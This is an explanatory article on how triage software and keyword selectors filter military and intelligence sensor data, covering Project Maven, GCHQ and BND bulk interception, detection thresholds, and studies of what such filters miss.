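# How triage algorithms decide what military analysts see

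## How machines came to filter sensor data before analysts see it

Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) is the collection and study of sensor data for military use. The sensors include cameras on drones and satellites, radars, and receivers that pick up radio and telephone signals. ISR analysts search the data for particular things, such as a missile launcher or a ship off its usual route, and report what they find to commanders. Commanders use the reports to avoid collisions, follow an enemy's movements and choose targets.

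Over the past decade the US military has put software between many of its sensors and its analysts. This software performs sensor triage, which means it selects, from a stream of sensor data, the part that people will look at. An item that it passes to a person is an alert. Everything else is a discard, whether the system deletes it or stores it unseen. Military officials stress that a person still checks the software's work, but that person can only reject bad alerts and cannot judge the discards.

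### More data than people to watch it

The shortage of analysts predates the software that filters sensor data for them. In 2008 the Intelligence Science Board, a US advisory panel, acknowledged that intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) data exceeded what the existing analysts could handle and that much of it was never reviewed (Cook, 2021, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence in ISR Operations*).

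As little as 5 percent of the data that ISR platforms collected reached US Navy analysts, according to RAND's *'Cloud' System Could Help Navy Analysts Consume Expanding Ocean of Data* (2014), a summary of its work for the Navy. Cook restates this more broadly, saying that analysts have access to as little as 5 percent of total ISR data. RAND was writing only about the Navy, and for analysts on ships it blamed much of the loss on slow connections. An analyst ashore with a fast connection could download a terabyte in four minutes, but the same download took three days at sea over a satellite channel. One flight by the Navy's new surveillance drone could produce 10 to 20 terabytes. Many files also had no tags describing their contents, so analysts had to download several large images to find the one they wanted. The 5 percent figure therefore measures how much data reached analysts, not how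 much they had time to examine.

In 2022 the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar said that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's imagery from its satellites, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. At that rate, keeping up with Maxar's satellites alone would take about 31,000 analysts working every day of the year. Cook reports that Robert Cardillo, while director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US government, projected that the agency would need 8 million new analysts to work through the drone video it expected over 20 years.

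Both numbers are estimates, and both assume that all the imagery is worth viewing. Even if they are off by a factor of ten, hiring would not close the gap. Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017), reporting on a speech by the general who directed the Pentagon's new project to automate the work, described adding even 1,000 analysts as neither realistic nor feasible.

### From Project Maven to the Maven Smart System

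Engineers have tried to automate imagery analysis since the Cold War. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026), a former NGA director for analysis, writes that the target-recognition programs of the 1980s and 1990s were still easily disrupted by weather, lighting and terrain. The field changed in the 2010s with deep learning, in which a neural network learns to recognise objects from large numbers of labelled examples.

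Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel at the Pentagon, proposed using such networks to analyse drone video. A colleague paid a start-up $120,000 to train one on unclassified footage, and the resulting demonstration put a white dot on the screen whenever a specific object appeared. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) retells this story from Katrina Manson's history of the project. The demonstration persuaded Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense. His founding memorandum of 26 April 2017, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (Department of Defense, 2017), gave the team the first task of supplying "computer vision algorithms for object detection, classification, and alerts", meaning software that recognises things in images, for drone video in the campaign against ISIS. In the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to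 Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, Cukor said the software would initially look for 38 classes of object, and he hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work.

The first deployment, in Somalia, went badly. The software analyzed each video frame separately, so its marks flickered as it detected an object in one frame and missed it in the next. It also marked far too much. Manson says in an interview with Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the operators stopped using it. The team then sent someone who understood drone-screen work to sit with the operators and adjust the software. The shape of the mark mattered too, because a solid blob could hide whatever a person was carrying on their shoulder, while an open box left it visible. Then, during a live raid, the software detected someone hiding in bushes whom none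 of the human screeners had seen. By Kraus's account, its detections were still wrong more often than right, but the episode won over some doubters. It also gives reason not to treat unaided human viewing as the gold standard.

Google, an early partner, left after its employees protested in 2018. Palantir, a data-analysis company, built the display that became the Maven Smart System, the platform on which people see the output of Maven's recognition software alongside other data. Maven itself is the wider military programme, which includes that software. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing the platform for targeting in 2020, and from 2022 it used Maven to pass the locations of possible Russian targets to Ukraine, 267 of them on the busiest day. According to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), the corps used about 20 people in exercises to match the performance of a celebrated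 targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000.

The system displays a map that draws on many feeds. CSIS reports that the Middle East command's version had 179 data sources in 2024. When a vision model finds a possible target in satellite or drone imagery, the object appears inside a yellow box. A user can confirm or correct the label, select the object, compare the aircraft or weapons that could reach it by time, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the result, all in the same program. The system also uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots. A former Maven technology chief told Manson that these models can process thousands of detections and identify patterns across time, so some users may now be reading one model's summary of what another model selected.

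The Maven platform had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and about 50,000 in January 2026. By September, a senior Pentagon official put the number above 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The growth coincided with the war against Iran. The Pentagon's AI chief said Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of that war. In October, the Marine Corps opened accounts to authorised personnel at every level of the commands covered (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

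User numbers overstate the filter's reach, though, because many people now open the platform for other reasons. Edwards (2026) notes in *Cameron Stanley*, an article on the AI chief's plans, that it also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting. Machine triage is well established in some kinds of work but barely present in others. Pierson, whose information runs to January 2026, complains that American intelligence organisations still rely heavily on analysts who scan imagery by hand.

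### One image, from sensor to decision

Outsiders know little about Maven's internal settings. Probasco thought it inappropriate to publish details of an operational system, and the project has been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests for years. But the general design of such a filter is publicly known, and an invented example shows where data gets lost.

Suppose a satellite photographs a valley that holds four vehicles. A tank stands in the open, a truck is half under trees, and a rocket launcher improvised from a lorry is parked by a barn. The fourth vehicle is just outside the frame, so the sensor never records it and no later stage can recover it. Cloud would have hidden all four vehicles from the sensor. A slow link between the satellite and the people waiting for the picture would also have kept them from seeing any of the vehicles, at least for a while.

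The image next goes to a detector, a neural network that looks for patches resembling the objects in its training examples. It gives each candidate a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how strongly the patch matches. Say the tank scores 0.94, the launcher 0.62, and the truck, whose outline is broken up by branches, 0.41. Conditions can lower these scores even when the software hasn't changed. Probasco found that soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps noticed their algorithm getting worse as the weather shifted, and Manson told Hendrix that ocean spray on a drone boat's lens could make an algorithm lose the vessel it was tracking.

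An item becomes an alert only if its score is above a threshold set by the operators. If they set it at 0.5, a truck that scores 0.41 produces no alert, just like bare ground, and the display doesn't show that it came close.

The software must label the two remaining objects, and it can only choose from its label set, the fixed list of object types that its makers trained it to recognise. The list has "tank" and "truck" but no improvised launcher, so the software passes the launcher on as a truck. The launcher is still in the data, but an analyst who has asked to see launchers will not find it.

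Ranking then decides the order in which alerts reach people, perhaps by score or by how important each type is to the mission. On a busy day, the tank is near the top of the queue and the supposed truck is 300th. Analysts get through only 200 alerts before their shift ends, so nobody opens the one for the truck.

Whether an analyst can catch something the software missed depends on the display. If the software draws boxes over a full image or live video, the boxes guide the analyst's attention, but a half-hidden truck the software missed is still in the picture, and an attentive person may spot it. The software saves more labour when it chooses which images to bring up or shows only cut-out patches, but then the analyst can't see anything it passed over.

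A commander sees less than the analysts do, receiving only the objects they have confirmed and the options for striking them. Manson told Hendrix that the developers of the Maven Smart System counted six points in their decision cycle where a person had taken part. By 2023 and 2024, software was replacing people at three of them, though a person still made the final decision to strike. Kraus quotes an officer in Manson's book who used the words "Accept. Accept. Accept." to describe agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession.

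### Counting what the filter misses

Each item the software examines has one of four possible outcomes. In another hypothetical case, the software searches 10,000 image tiles, 100 of which contain something relevant.

| | Relevant object in the tile | No relevant object |
|---|---|---|
| Software raises an alert | Hit: 80 | False alarm: 400 |
| Software raises no alert | Missed detection: 20 | Correct rejection: 9,500 |

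Prevalence is the share of items searched by the software that are relevant, here 100 in 10,000, or 1 percent. Recall is the share of relevant items that become alerts, here 80 of 100, or 80 percent. The false omission rate is the share of discarded items that were relevant, here 20 of 9,520, or about 0.2 percent. The last two figures describe the same 20 misses, but the false omission rate makes the software look much better. When relevant objects are rare, almost all discards show empty ground, so the rate can be very low even when the software misses a fifth of the targets.

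The analyst in this example receives 480 alerts. A careful analyst can reject all 400 false alarms but cannot find the other 20 targets, because they are not among the 480 tiles. If the analyst confirms 90 percent of the hits, the combined recall of analyst and software is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent. As long as the analyst sees only alerts, review can lower recall but cannot raise it. The analyst also cannot calculate recall from the alerts alone, because the calculation requires the number of targets the filter missed, and nobody has reviewed the tiles that contain them.

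The filter may still be far better than the old way of working. Before Maven, drones in Iraq and Afghanistan sometimes filmed around the clock and, as CSIS notes, no one reviewed any of the footage. If the same analyst had no software and time for only 480 tiles picked at random, they would find about five targets on average, even if they recognized every target in those tiles. They would miss about 95, compared with 20 when using the filter.

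That comparison makes the software look somewhat better than it is, because analysts do not choose what to watch at random. They look where they have reason to expect something. People can also easily assume that a tape has nothing on it when software has searched it without raising an alert, even though no person has watched it. They would not assume this about a tape they knew had simply been left unwatched. Gaps in coverage used to depend largely on how many people were on shift, but the filter's gaps depend on its training and settings, so it can miss the same kind of object every time.

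## Keyword selectors in signals intelligence

Signals intelligence, the interception of radio, telephone and internet traffic, is an older case of sensor triage than drone video. Agencies were intercepting more than they could listen to long before drones produced more video than analysts could watch. This case is also unusually well documented, because parliaments and courts have investigated it. People write the list of selectors used to filter the traffic. Each selector is a phone number, address, keyword or rule that picks out communications.

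A simple selector either matches a message or doesn't, whereas an image detector gives a score. Anyone allowed to read the list of selectors can also predict much of what it will miss, which nobody can do by reading the millions of numbers inside a neural network.

### The ECHELON dictionaries

In 1996 the New Zealand author Nicky Hager described ECHELON, a network through which the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly intercepted satellite communications. Hager had interviewed more than 50 people involved in intelligence work. By this account, the network's computers, known as Dictionaries, compared messages with lists of keywords and addresses and kept the ones that matched. Each country had its own list, but the Americans also entered keywords into their partners' stations. Hager told a European Parliament inquiry that the British had no control over the screening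 at their own station in Morwenstow and did not know what it collected, because the results went straight to the United States.

The European Parliament's *Resolution on the existence of a global system* (2001) concluded that the five-country system certainly existed and that it intercepted private and commercial communications. The official summary, *Echelon interception system* (2001), concedes that the inquiry had no formal proof and relied on many statements that agreed with each other. The inquiry also thought the system much weaker than press reports had suggested, because satellites carried only a small share of the traffic in busy regions and the agencies had too few analysts to read what the computers picked out.

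The evidence for the Dictionaries themselves is thinner and comes mainly from Hager and from the British journalist Duncan Campbell, who drew partly on Hager's work. Keyword filtering in general is easier to establish because former CIA director James Woolsey admitted to it in a newspaper article about American spying on European companies. "We use computers to sort through data by using keywords," he wrote, as quoted in Telepolis' *Germany, UK breaching human rights with NSA spy link-up*.

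Keyword selectors worked on faxes, telexes and emails. According to the inquiry, computers could identify a particular voice they had learned, but could not yet reliably recognise words spoken by just anyone. This is hard to reconcile with an account from Mike Frost, a former Canadian intelligence employee. Frost said that a computer caught a keyword when a woman used an ambiguous phrase on the telephone, and that an unsure analyst put her name and number in a database of possible terrorists. Unlike a missed message, the false alarm he described reached a person and left a record.

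### How British bulk interception narrows the traffic

The fullest public description of a more modern system comes from Britain. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, leaked documents about the programmes of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which had access to secret evidence, then examined the programmes. Its report *Privacy and Security* (2015) describes how GCHQ narrowed down the traffic in stages.

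GCHQ first chose which bearers to tap. Bearers are channels inside fibre-optic cables, and the core of the internet consisted of about 100,000 of them, each able to carry 10 gigabits a second. GCHQ could access a small percentage of these and tapped only a fraction of that percentage at any one time. It surveyed the traffic for a few seconds or minutes at a time and picked the bearers most likely to carry something valuable, so a message that travelled only over other bearers never entered the system.

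GCHQ then searched every bearer it tapped for simple selectors, which are identifiers of known targets, such as an email address. The system collected whatever matched and automatically discarded the rest. There were still too many matches to read, so analysts picked out the most promising and never looked at the vast majority. The committee called this striking because every one of these messages was connected to a known target.

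A second system covered fewer bearers and could look for people GCHQ did not yet know about. It first applied broad selection rules that discarded most of the traffic. Computers then searched the rest with complex queries, each combining perhaps three or four criteria, and put the results in an index that resembled a page of search-engine results. Analysts used the index to decide which items to open. They could write additional complex queries, but could not browse freely or open anything outside the index.

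The committee noted that combining criteria greatly reduces false alarms. It also increases missed detections. For example, if each of four independent criteria matches 90 percent of relevant messages and 1 percent of irrelevant ones, a query that requires all four lets through only one irrelevant message in 100 million, but it finds only about 66 percent (0.9⁴) of the relevant ones. These numbers are invented, and real criteria overlap, but each added criterion can still exclude relevant messages.

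In the published report, asterisks replace the number of selectors and nearly all of the proportions of traffic that passed each stage. The remaining text shows that analysts examined some number of "thousand items a day" and that "thousands of billions" of communications crossed the internet daily. These figures imply that GCHQ analysts opened fewer than one communication in a million.

German figures are more complete. The European Parliament's inquiry found that in 2000 about 10 million international communications went to or from Germany each day, some 800,000 of them by satellite. The foreign intelligence service, the BND, ran about 75,000 through its search engine, less than 1 percent. Twenty years later, the BND could monitor 1.2 trillion internet connections a day at an exchange in Frankfurt, according to press reports summarised by Janes (2020). Filtering reduced these to roughly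 150,000 communications, to which the BND applied more than 100,000 search terms. The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 19 May 2020* (2020) reports that, after a manual check, staff forwarded an average of 260 items a day to the departments that wanted them.

Dividing 260 by 1.2 trillion does not give a valid selection rate, because one email can involve many connections and the 260 items may not all have come from Frankfurt. Even a valid rate would not measure how well the filter works, because it does not count missed detections.

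### A message that matches nothing

Suppose two people are planning to bomb a railway station. One uses a new email account to tell the other, whom no agency has noticed, that the party is on Thursday and the cake should go to the north door. No selector covers either address, and nobody has listed "party" or "cake" as a keyword, because millions of people use those words every day.

GCHQ misses the email if it travels over a bearer the agency has not tapped. If the bearer is tapped, the first system compares the email with the simple selectors, finds no match and discards it.

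If the second system also covers that bearer, a copy may pass the broad selection rules and be held for the complex queries. The real criteria are secret, but one query might look for a new account, in a particular city, sending a message that names an explosive. The email would meet the first two conditions but not the third, so it would never reach the index. According to *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), a European Court of Human Rights ruling on the British system before later reforms, GCHQ kept such material for a few days and then deleted it automatically.

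Nobody notices when a query misses a relevant message, because the index lists only matches. An analyst who wonders what the query missed is not allowed to read the rest, under the rule that protects ordinary people's mail. The person who wrote the query sees that it returns useful messages and has no reason to change it. If a missed message was about a bomb that later goes off, investigators may learn the sender's and recipient's addresses, but by then they cannot recover the text.

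Analysts might still recover the link between the two plotters. A different rule let GCHQ keep communications data, meaning who contacted whom, when and from where, for up to several months even when no query had selected it. The British government told the court that analysts found unknown threats by piecing together small items of this data, some of which had looked worthless at first. The parliamentary committee was surprised to learn that GCHQ valued this data more than the content of messages. A query about patterns of contact might therefore have found the plotters without any keyword, if someone had thought of the right pattern. If the plotters never acted, probably no one would ever search the data for them.

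The German record suggests that misses of this kind happen in practice. The European Parliament's inquiry reported that the BND had 2,000 search terms for nuclear proliferation, 1,000 for the arms trade, 500 for terrorism and 400 for drug trafficking. It found the method relatively unsuccessful against terrorism and drugs. A likely reason is that someone ordering centrifuge parts has to name them, whereas a drug dealer can call the goods anything. But the BND also had fewer terms for those subjects, and terrorists may simply have sent fewer faxes by satellite, so the comparison is only suggestive.

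### Who checks the selectors

The European Court of Human Rights took the list seriously because the choice of selectors "determines which communications will be eligible for examination by an analyst". It accepted that a state may intercept communications in bulk but found three basic faults in the British arrangements. A minister, rather than someone independent of the government, approved the warrants. The warrant applications did not state even the categories of selectors that GCHQ would use. Analysts could add a selector tied to an identifiable person without anyone else approving it first. All 17 judges found a violation of the right to private life, according to the court's press release, *UK surveillance regime* (2021).

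GCHQ required analysts who added a selector to choose a reason from a drop-down menu and explain in writing why the selector was necessary and proportionate. An outside commissioner could audit these records and in 2016 praised their quality. The government argued that listing individual selectors in the warrant was unworkable, because GCHQ used many thousands of them and sometimes had to change them quickly. The court accepted this, so it asked only for categories of selectors in the warrant.

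It emerged in 2015 that Germany's BND had been running search terms supplied by its American partner, the National Security Agency (NSA), and that some of them targeted European governments and companies. Hager had described a similar practice at Morwenstow 14 years earlier. A German parliamentary inquiry into the NSA led to a new law in 2016. According to Lawfare, the law let the BND collect the content of communications only by using discrete search terms and required it to report to an independent panel. The panel's former chair told the Constitutional Court that foreign partners' demands for secrecy had limited the panel's oversight in practice.

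In 2020 the Constitutional Court found the law incompatible with the constitution, ruling that the constitution protects foreigners abroad as well as people in Germany. It set special requirements for search terms from foreign services, including an assessment of the terms themselves. It also required continuous independent oversight by a court-like body and by officials who could make random checks of legality.

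Both countries have since tightened their rules. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 replaced the law that the Strasbourg judges examined. It requires a judicial commissioner to approve a bulk warrant after the minister has signed it, and amendments in 2024 kept this requirement. Since 2022, Germany has had an Independent Control Council whose members include former federal judges. In the United States, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the NSA collect communications using selectors associated with non-Americans whom it reasonably believes to be abroad. Under the 2024 renewal, which ran until April 2026, a special court reviewed the government's general procedures each year but did not approve individual selectors.

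All of these checks are meant to catch improper selection. GCHQ analysts had to remove a selector promptly if the intended target turned out not to be using it, and to review within three months any selector used to discover new targets. The government described no similar duty to look for selectors missing from the list. The BND's quality department goes slightly further by checking each search term for plausibility as well as legality before use, but it judges only terms that someone has already proposed. The random checks that the Constitutional Court called for concern whether the BND follows the law, and a lawful filter can still miss most of what it is meant to find.

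Reviews of whether bulk interception works have not established its filters' recall, the share of relevant communications they catch. GCHQ gave the parliamentary committee case studies of its successes, which convinced the committee but remain secret. An official review in 2016 concluded that the agencies had made an operational case for their bulk powers, but Liberty (2021), a British civil-liberties group, objected that the review had failed to test whether the powers were necessary. Case studies can show that a filter catches some relevant communications, but not how many it misses.

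There is a good reason for the omission. To estimate what the selectors miss, someone would have to read a sample of the discarded messages, which are private and which no rule has given anyone grounds to read. German law went further in 2001 and gave the BND no legal basis for analysing unmatched messages at all. Measuring missed detections would therefore require the intrusion that the rules exist to prevent. This reason is much weaker for satellite pictures of tanks and launchers.

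### Whether machine scanning is already an intrusion

Courts and campaigners have argued about whether a computer intrudes on anyone's privacy when it scans a message and discards it. The British government told the European Court of Human Rights that it does not, or does so only minimally. In the government's view, there was no meaningful interference if GCHQ discarded a message almost instantly or held it for a few days in an "amorphous soup" of data. Interference began when GCHQ indexed the message or an analyst examined it.

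The applicants, a group of campaigners, journalists and charities, answered that interception, storage, automated processing and examination were each a separate intrusion. They compared the stored data to a well-indexed library in which the state could quickly find whatever it wanted. They argued that improvements in machine learning made this worse, because software could now be used to infer a great deal about people without anyone reading their messages. Liberty and three other groups had already told the parliamentary committee that they opposed bulk collection on principle. When its members asked whether they would still oppose it if it would have prevented terrorist attacks, campaigners said yes. The committee rejected their position and said most of the public would too.

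The court held that the right to private life applies as soon as a message is intercepted, but that collecting the message and immediately discarding it is not a particularly significant interference. In its view, the intrusion grows as selectors pick out particular people, and the need for safeguards is greatest when an analyst examines what they wrote.

If scanning a message already affects privacy, human judgment begins with the people who choose the bearers and write the selectors, since they decide whose messages the machine will pull out. The court's demand for checks on selectors fits this account better than the view that privacy is at stake only once a person reads something, in which case human judgment seems to begin with the analyst. The government's own argument also fits it better, though less obviously. The government argued that meaningful interference begins when a message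 goes onto the index, which a computer compiles. The last person to make a choice before then is whoever wrote the query, perhaps months earlier and without having seen the message.

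## How the detection threshold decides what is shown

An image detector assigns scores to both tanks and bare rock, and only items that score above the threshold become alerts. The threshold therefore determines how many targets analysts see and how many images without targets they must look through to find them.

The chance that an object scoring 0.6 is a tank depends on how often tanks score around 0.6 and how often everything else does, so it isn't necessarily 60 percent.

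### Overlapping scores

By 1954, engineers working on radar and other electronic signals had developed a mathematical account of this choice, called signal detection theory. In this theory, targets and non-targets produce overlapping ranges of scores. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate this with glaucoma, a disease that usually raises the pressure inside the eye. In their made-up figures, healthy eyes measure anywhere from 0 to 40 units and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. A doctor who diagnoses glaucoma at 30 or above will misdiagnose some healthy people and miss some patients who have the disease. Lowering the threshold catches more cases but also misdiagnoses more healthy people. Reducing both errors at once requires better evidence, so that the two ranges overlap less.

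The theory uses a number called d-prime (d′) to measure how far apart the ranges are. It is the average target score minus the average non-target score, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their average. The simplest version assumes that both groups' scores follow a bell-shaped normal curve with the same spread. A detector with a d′ of 0 does no better than chance. Given one tile with a target and one without, a detector with a d′ of 3 would score the target tile higher 98 percent of the time.

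Each threshold gives a detector one hit rate and one false-alarm rate. Plotting these pairs gives the trade-off curve, called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC). Changing the threshold moves the detector along its curve, while a better detector has a higher curve.

A single accuracy figure can therefore mislead. Swets and colleagues give the example of a mammogram reader who finds 80 of 100 cancers and wrongly flags 20 of 100 healthy women. With a lower threshold, the reader finds 95 cancers and wrongly flags 50 healthy women. Under the normal model, the d′ values are 1.68 and 1.64, so the two results reflect almost the same skill and differ mainly in caution.

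### Weighing misses against false alarms

The best threshold depends on how common targets are and how harmful each kind of error is. Choosing it also requires the likelihood ratio, which is how often targets produce a given score divided by how often non-targets do. In the glaucoma example, diseased eyes are about twice as likely as healthy ones to measure 30 units, so the likelihood ratio there is about 2. At 20 units it is one half.

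Let p be the prevalence. Before anyone looks at the score, the odds that an item is a target are p to (1 − p). Multiplying those odds by the likelihood ratio gives the odds once the score is known. Hiding the item does harm only if it is a target, and showing it wastes effort only if it isn't. Showing it is the better bet when the odds that it is a target exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. Rearranged, the rule is to show an item when

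likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Swets and colleagues credit this result to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who published it in 1954. Their version counts the benefits of correct decisions separately, while the costs here include them.

Suppose a detector with a d′ of 3 searches 1,000,000 image tiles, 100 of which contain targets. The first term of the rule is then 9,999. If one miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the detector should show every tile with a likelihood ratio above about 10. It would then produce roughly 11,800 alerts and find 77 targets. If a miss were only as bad as one false alarm, the detector would produce about eight alerts and miss 94 of the 100 targets.

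A false alarm wastes an analyst's time, and if a reviewer accepts it, it can lead to a strike on the wrong target. The potential harm also depends on the location. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, the journalist Katrina Manson describes an argument she has heard for tolerating more algorithmic error in a stretch of sea that civilian ships have had time to leave. The argument was about autonomous weapons, but it also applies to alerts.

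Probably few military units work out such costs. Pierson writes that American intelligence organisations have little doctrine for handling confidence scores or uncertainty.

### When staffing sets the threshold

A simpler method is to raise the threshold until the software produces only as many alerts as the staff can review. The table applies this method to the same detector. The last column shows how many false alarms would have to be as bad as one miss for the cost rule to give the same threshold.

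| Tiles searched | Targets present | Alerts reviewed | Targets found | Recall | False alarms treated as equal to one miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 2,000 | 55 | 55% | 160 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 4,000 | 63 | 63% | 310 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 20,000 | 83 | 83% | 1,900 |
| 10,000,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 281 | 28% | 20 |

Even this very good detector finds barely half of the targets when the queue holds only 2,000 alerts. The small fraction of the 999,900 empty tiles that score high fills most of the queue. Doubling the number of alerts to 4,000 adds about nine targets, and another 16,000 alerts add about 20 more.

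When staff can review only 2,000 alerts, it is still sensible to review the 2,000 highest-scoring tiles. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* explains that a cut-off on the likelihood ratio gives the most hits for any given rate of false alarms. In this example a higher score always means a higher likelihood ratio, so no other choice of 2,000 tiles would be expected to find more targets.

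In the last row, new sensors bring in ten times as many tiles and targets, but the staff doesn't grow. Keeping the number of alerts at 2,000 requires raising the threshold from 2.9 to 3.6 standard deviations above the average empty tile. Recall falls to 28 percent and the number of missed targets rises from 45 to 719, although nobody decided that targets had become less important. The analysts might think the filter had improved, because 14 percent of their alerts would be real instead of 3 percent.

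Something similar happened at U.S. Bank. American banks must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury, and U.S. Bank's software scored each transaction by how unusual it was for the customer. According to the Justice Department's *Statement of Facts*, which the bank's parent company accepted as accurate in a 2018 settlement, the bank set a monthly number of alerts rather than a score above which every transaction would raise one. It cut that number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as the bank grew. In internal memoranda, the bank usually justified the cuts as a way to free investigators for a separate set of detection rules that worked better, but it also capped alerts from the six rules in that set that generated the most.

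The bank had good evidence that it was missing suspicious activity. Until April 2012 its investigators reviewed samples of items that fell just below the alert threshold for some of its rules. In late 2011 the employee in charge of these tests told a superior that 30 to 80 percent of the sampled items, depending on the rule, had led to a report to the Treasury. FinCEN, the Treasury agency that receives such reports, gives an average of 50 percent in its *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018).

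Under the cost rule, the odds that an item at the threshold is real should equal the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If half of the items just below the threshold deserved a report, the odds were even, so the bank was treating an unnecessary review as equally bad as a missed report. Probably no one there would have defended that choice openly.

Staff wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank had too few investigators to handle more alerts, so it stopped the tests. A new compliance officer then ordered the bank to stop generating a fixed number of alerts from its scoring software. In February 2013 the bank switched to a fixed score threshold, chosen to produce about 500 alerts a month. The size of its staff still determined the threshold. According to FinCEN, a later review of part of the period led the bank to file 1,528 overdue reports on more than $318 million of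 suspicious activity that its limits on alerts had hidden.

Maven's settings are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether its users choose thresholds this way. But its users face the same problem whenever the number of images grows faster than the number of analysts.

### A threshold tested on 114,229 mammograms

Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, used real images to measure the effect of moving a threshold. They scored 114,229 screening mammograms from one institution with Mirai, an open-source model that estimates the risk of breast cancer within a year. For each possible cut-off, they then calculated what would have happened if radiologists had never seen the mammograms that scored at or below it.

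The study was a simulation using mammograms that radiologists had already read. Every patient had at least a year of follow-up, so the researchers knew which 864 examinations involved cancer, including cancers the radiologists had missed.

| Cut-off | Examinations removed | Cancers removed | Removed cancers that radiologists had caught | Gross false omission rate | Net false omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
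| 0.02 | 11,287 (10%) | 3 | 2 | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| 0.05 | 41,127 (36%) | 49 | 30 | 0.12% | 0.07% |
| 0.10 | 63,927 (56%) | 123 | 75 | 0.19% | 0.12% |
| 0.20 | 85,220 (75%) | 223 | 141 | 0.26% | 0.17% |
| 0.50 | 107,506 (94%) | 475 | 344 | 0.44% | 0.32% |

A cut-off of 0.05 removes 36 percent of the caseload, including 49 cancers. A cut-off of 0.20 removes 75 percent, including 223 cancers, about a quarter of the total. Raising the cut-off removes more cancers per examination, from about one in 840 at 0.05 to about one in 250 among the additional examinations removed at 0.20.

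The gross false omission rate counts every cancer among the removed examinations. It overstates the harm the filter does, because radiologists also miss cancers when they read everything. At the 0.20 cut-off, the removed examinations included 223 cancers, of which radiologists had missed 82. The net rate counts only the other 141, which the radiologists had caught and the filter would have hidden.

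The adjusted rate also subtracts cancers that radiologists might newly find. At the 0.20 cut-off, the remaining examinations included 66 cancers that the radiologists had originally missed. They might catch some of these if they had fewer images to read and knew the software had rated those images as more suspicious. For illustration, Bernstein and colleagues assume that they would catch 30 percent, or about 20. Subtracting 20 from 141 leaves 121 additional missed cancers and an adjusted rate of 0.14 percent. At 0.05, the same assumption gives about 39 newly found cancers and 30 newly hidden ones, so the researchers estimate no additional misses.

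The researchers say the 30 percent is hypothetical and the true rate is unknown. They also tried 10, 50 and 70 percent. At the 0.05 cut-off, the filter avoids increasing the number of missed cancers only if radiologists catch at least 23 percent of the cancers they used to miss. If they caught 10 percent, the filter would cause about 17 additional misses. The 0.20 cut-off increases the number under any assumption, because even if radiologists found all 66 cancers they used to miss, there would still be 75 more missed cancers than before. Only trials with radiologists reading filtered images can show which assumption is realistic.

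The net miss rate depends on what people would have found without the filter. In this study radiologists had read every image, but much of the drone footage that software now searches would otherwise have gone unwatched. A military filter could therefore have a high gross miss rate and still hide few things that an analyst would have seen without it.

The researchers chose the first of the two main cut-offs, 0.05, because it avoids additional missed cancers if the 30 percent assumption holds. They chose the second, 0.20, which they call mathematically optimal, because it maximises Youden's J, a common measure equal to the share of sick people a test catches plus the share of healthy people it clears, minus one. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) shows that maximising J implies a judgement about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. It amounts to setting the likelihood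 ratio in the cost rule at 1. With cancer in 0.76 percent of examinations, that makes one missed cancer as bad as 131 false alarms. In the tile example, where targets are much rarer, maximising J would make one miss as bad as 9,999 false alarms, and analysts would receive about 67,000 alerts.

Bernstein and colleagues avoid methods that need explicit values for each outcome, because such values are hard to define and may be hard to justify ethically. That concern is fair, and would apply even more to a missed rocket launcher. But Smits points out that any cut-off is the best one for some ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false alarm. A cut-off chosen without stating that ratio still implies one, which is then harder for anyone to object to.

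### Maven's accuracy in different terrain

Public figures for Maven's accuracy are scattered and mostly old. In December 2017, a week into its first combat trials, its software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, which credits the news site Defense One.

The best-known comparison comes from Manson's 2024 Bloomberg article *AI Warfare Is Already Here*. According to Nordot's summary, soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so closer to 60 percent of the time, and only 30 percent in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, another summary of Bloomberg's reporting, gives the first two figures for objects in general. It adds that the training data emphasised deserts and that the software did worse elsewhere.

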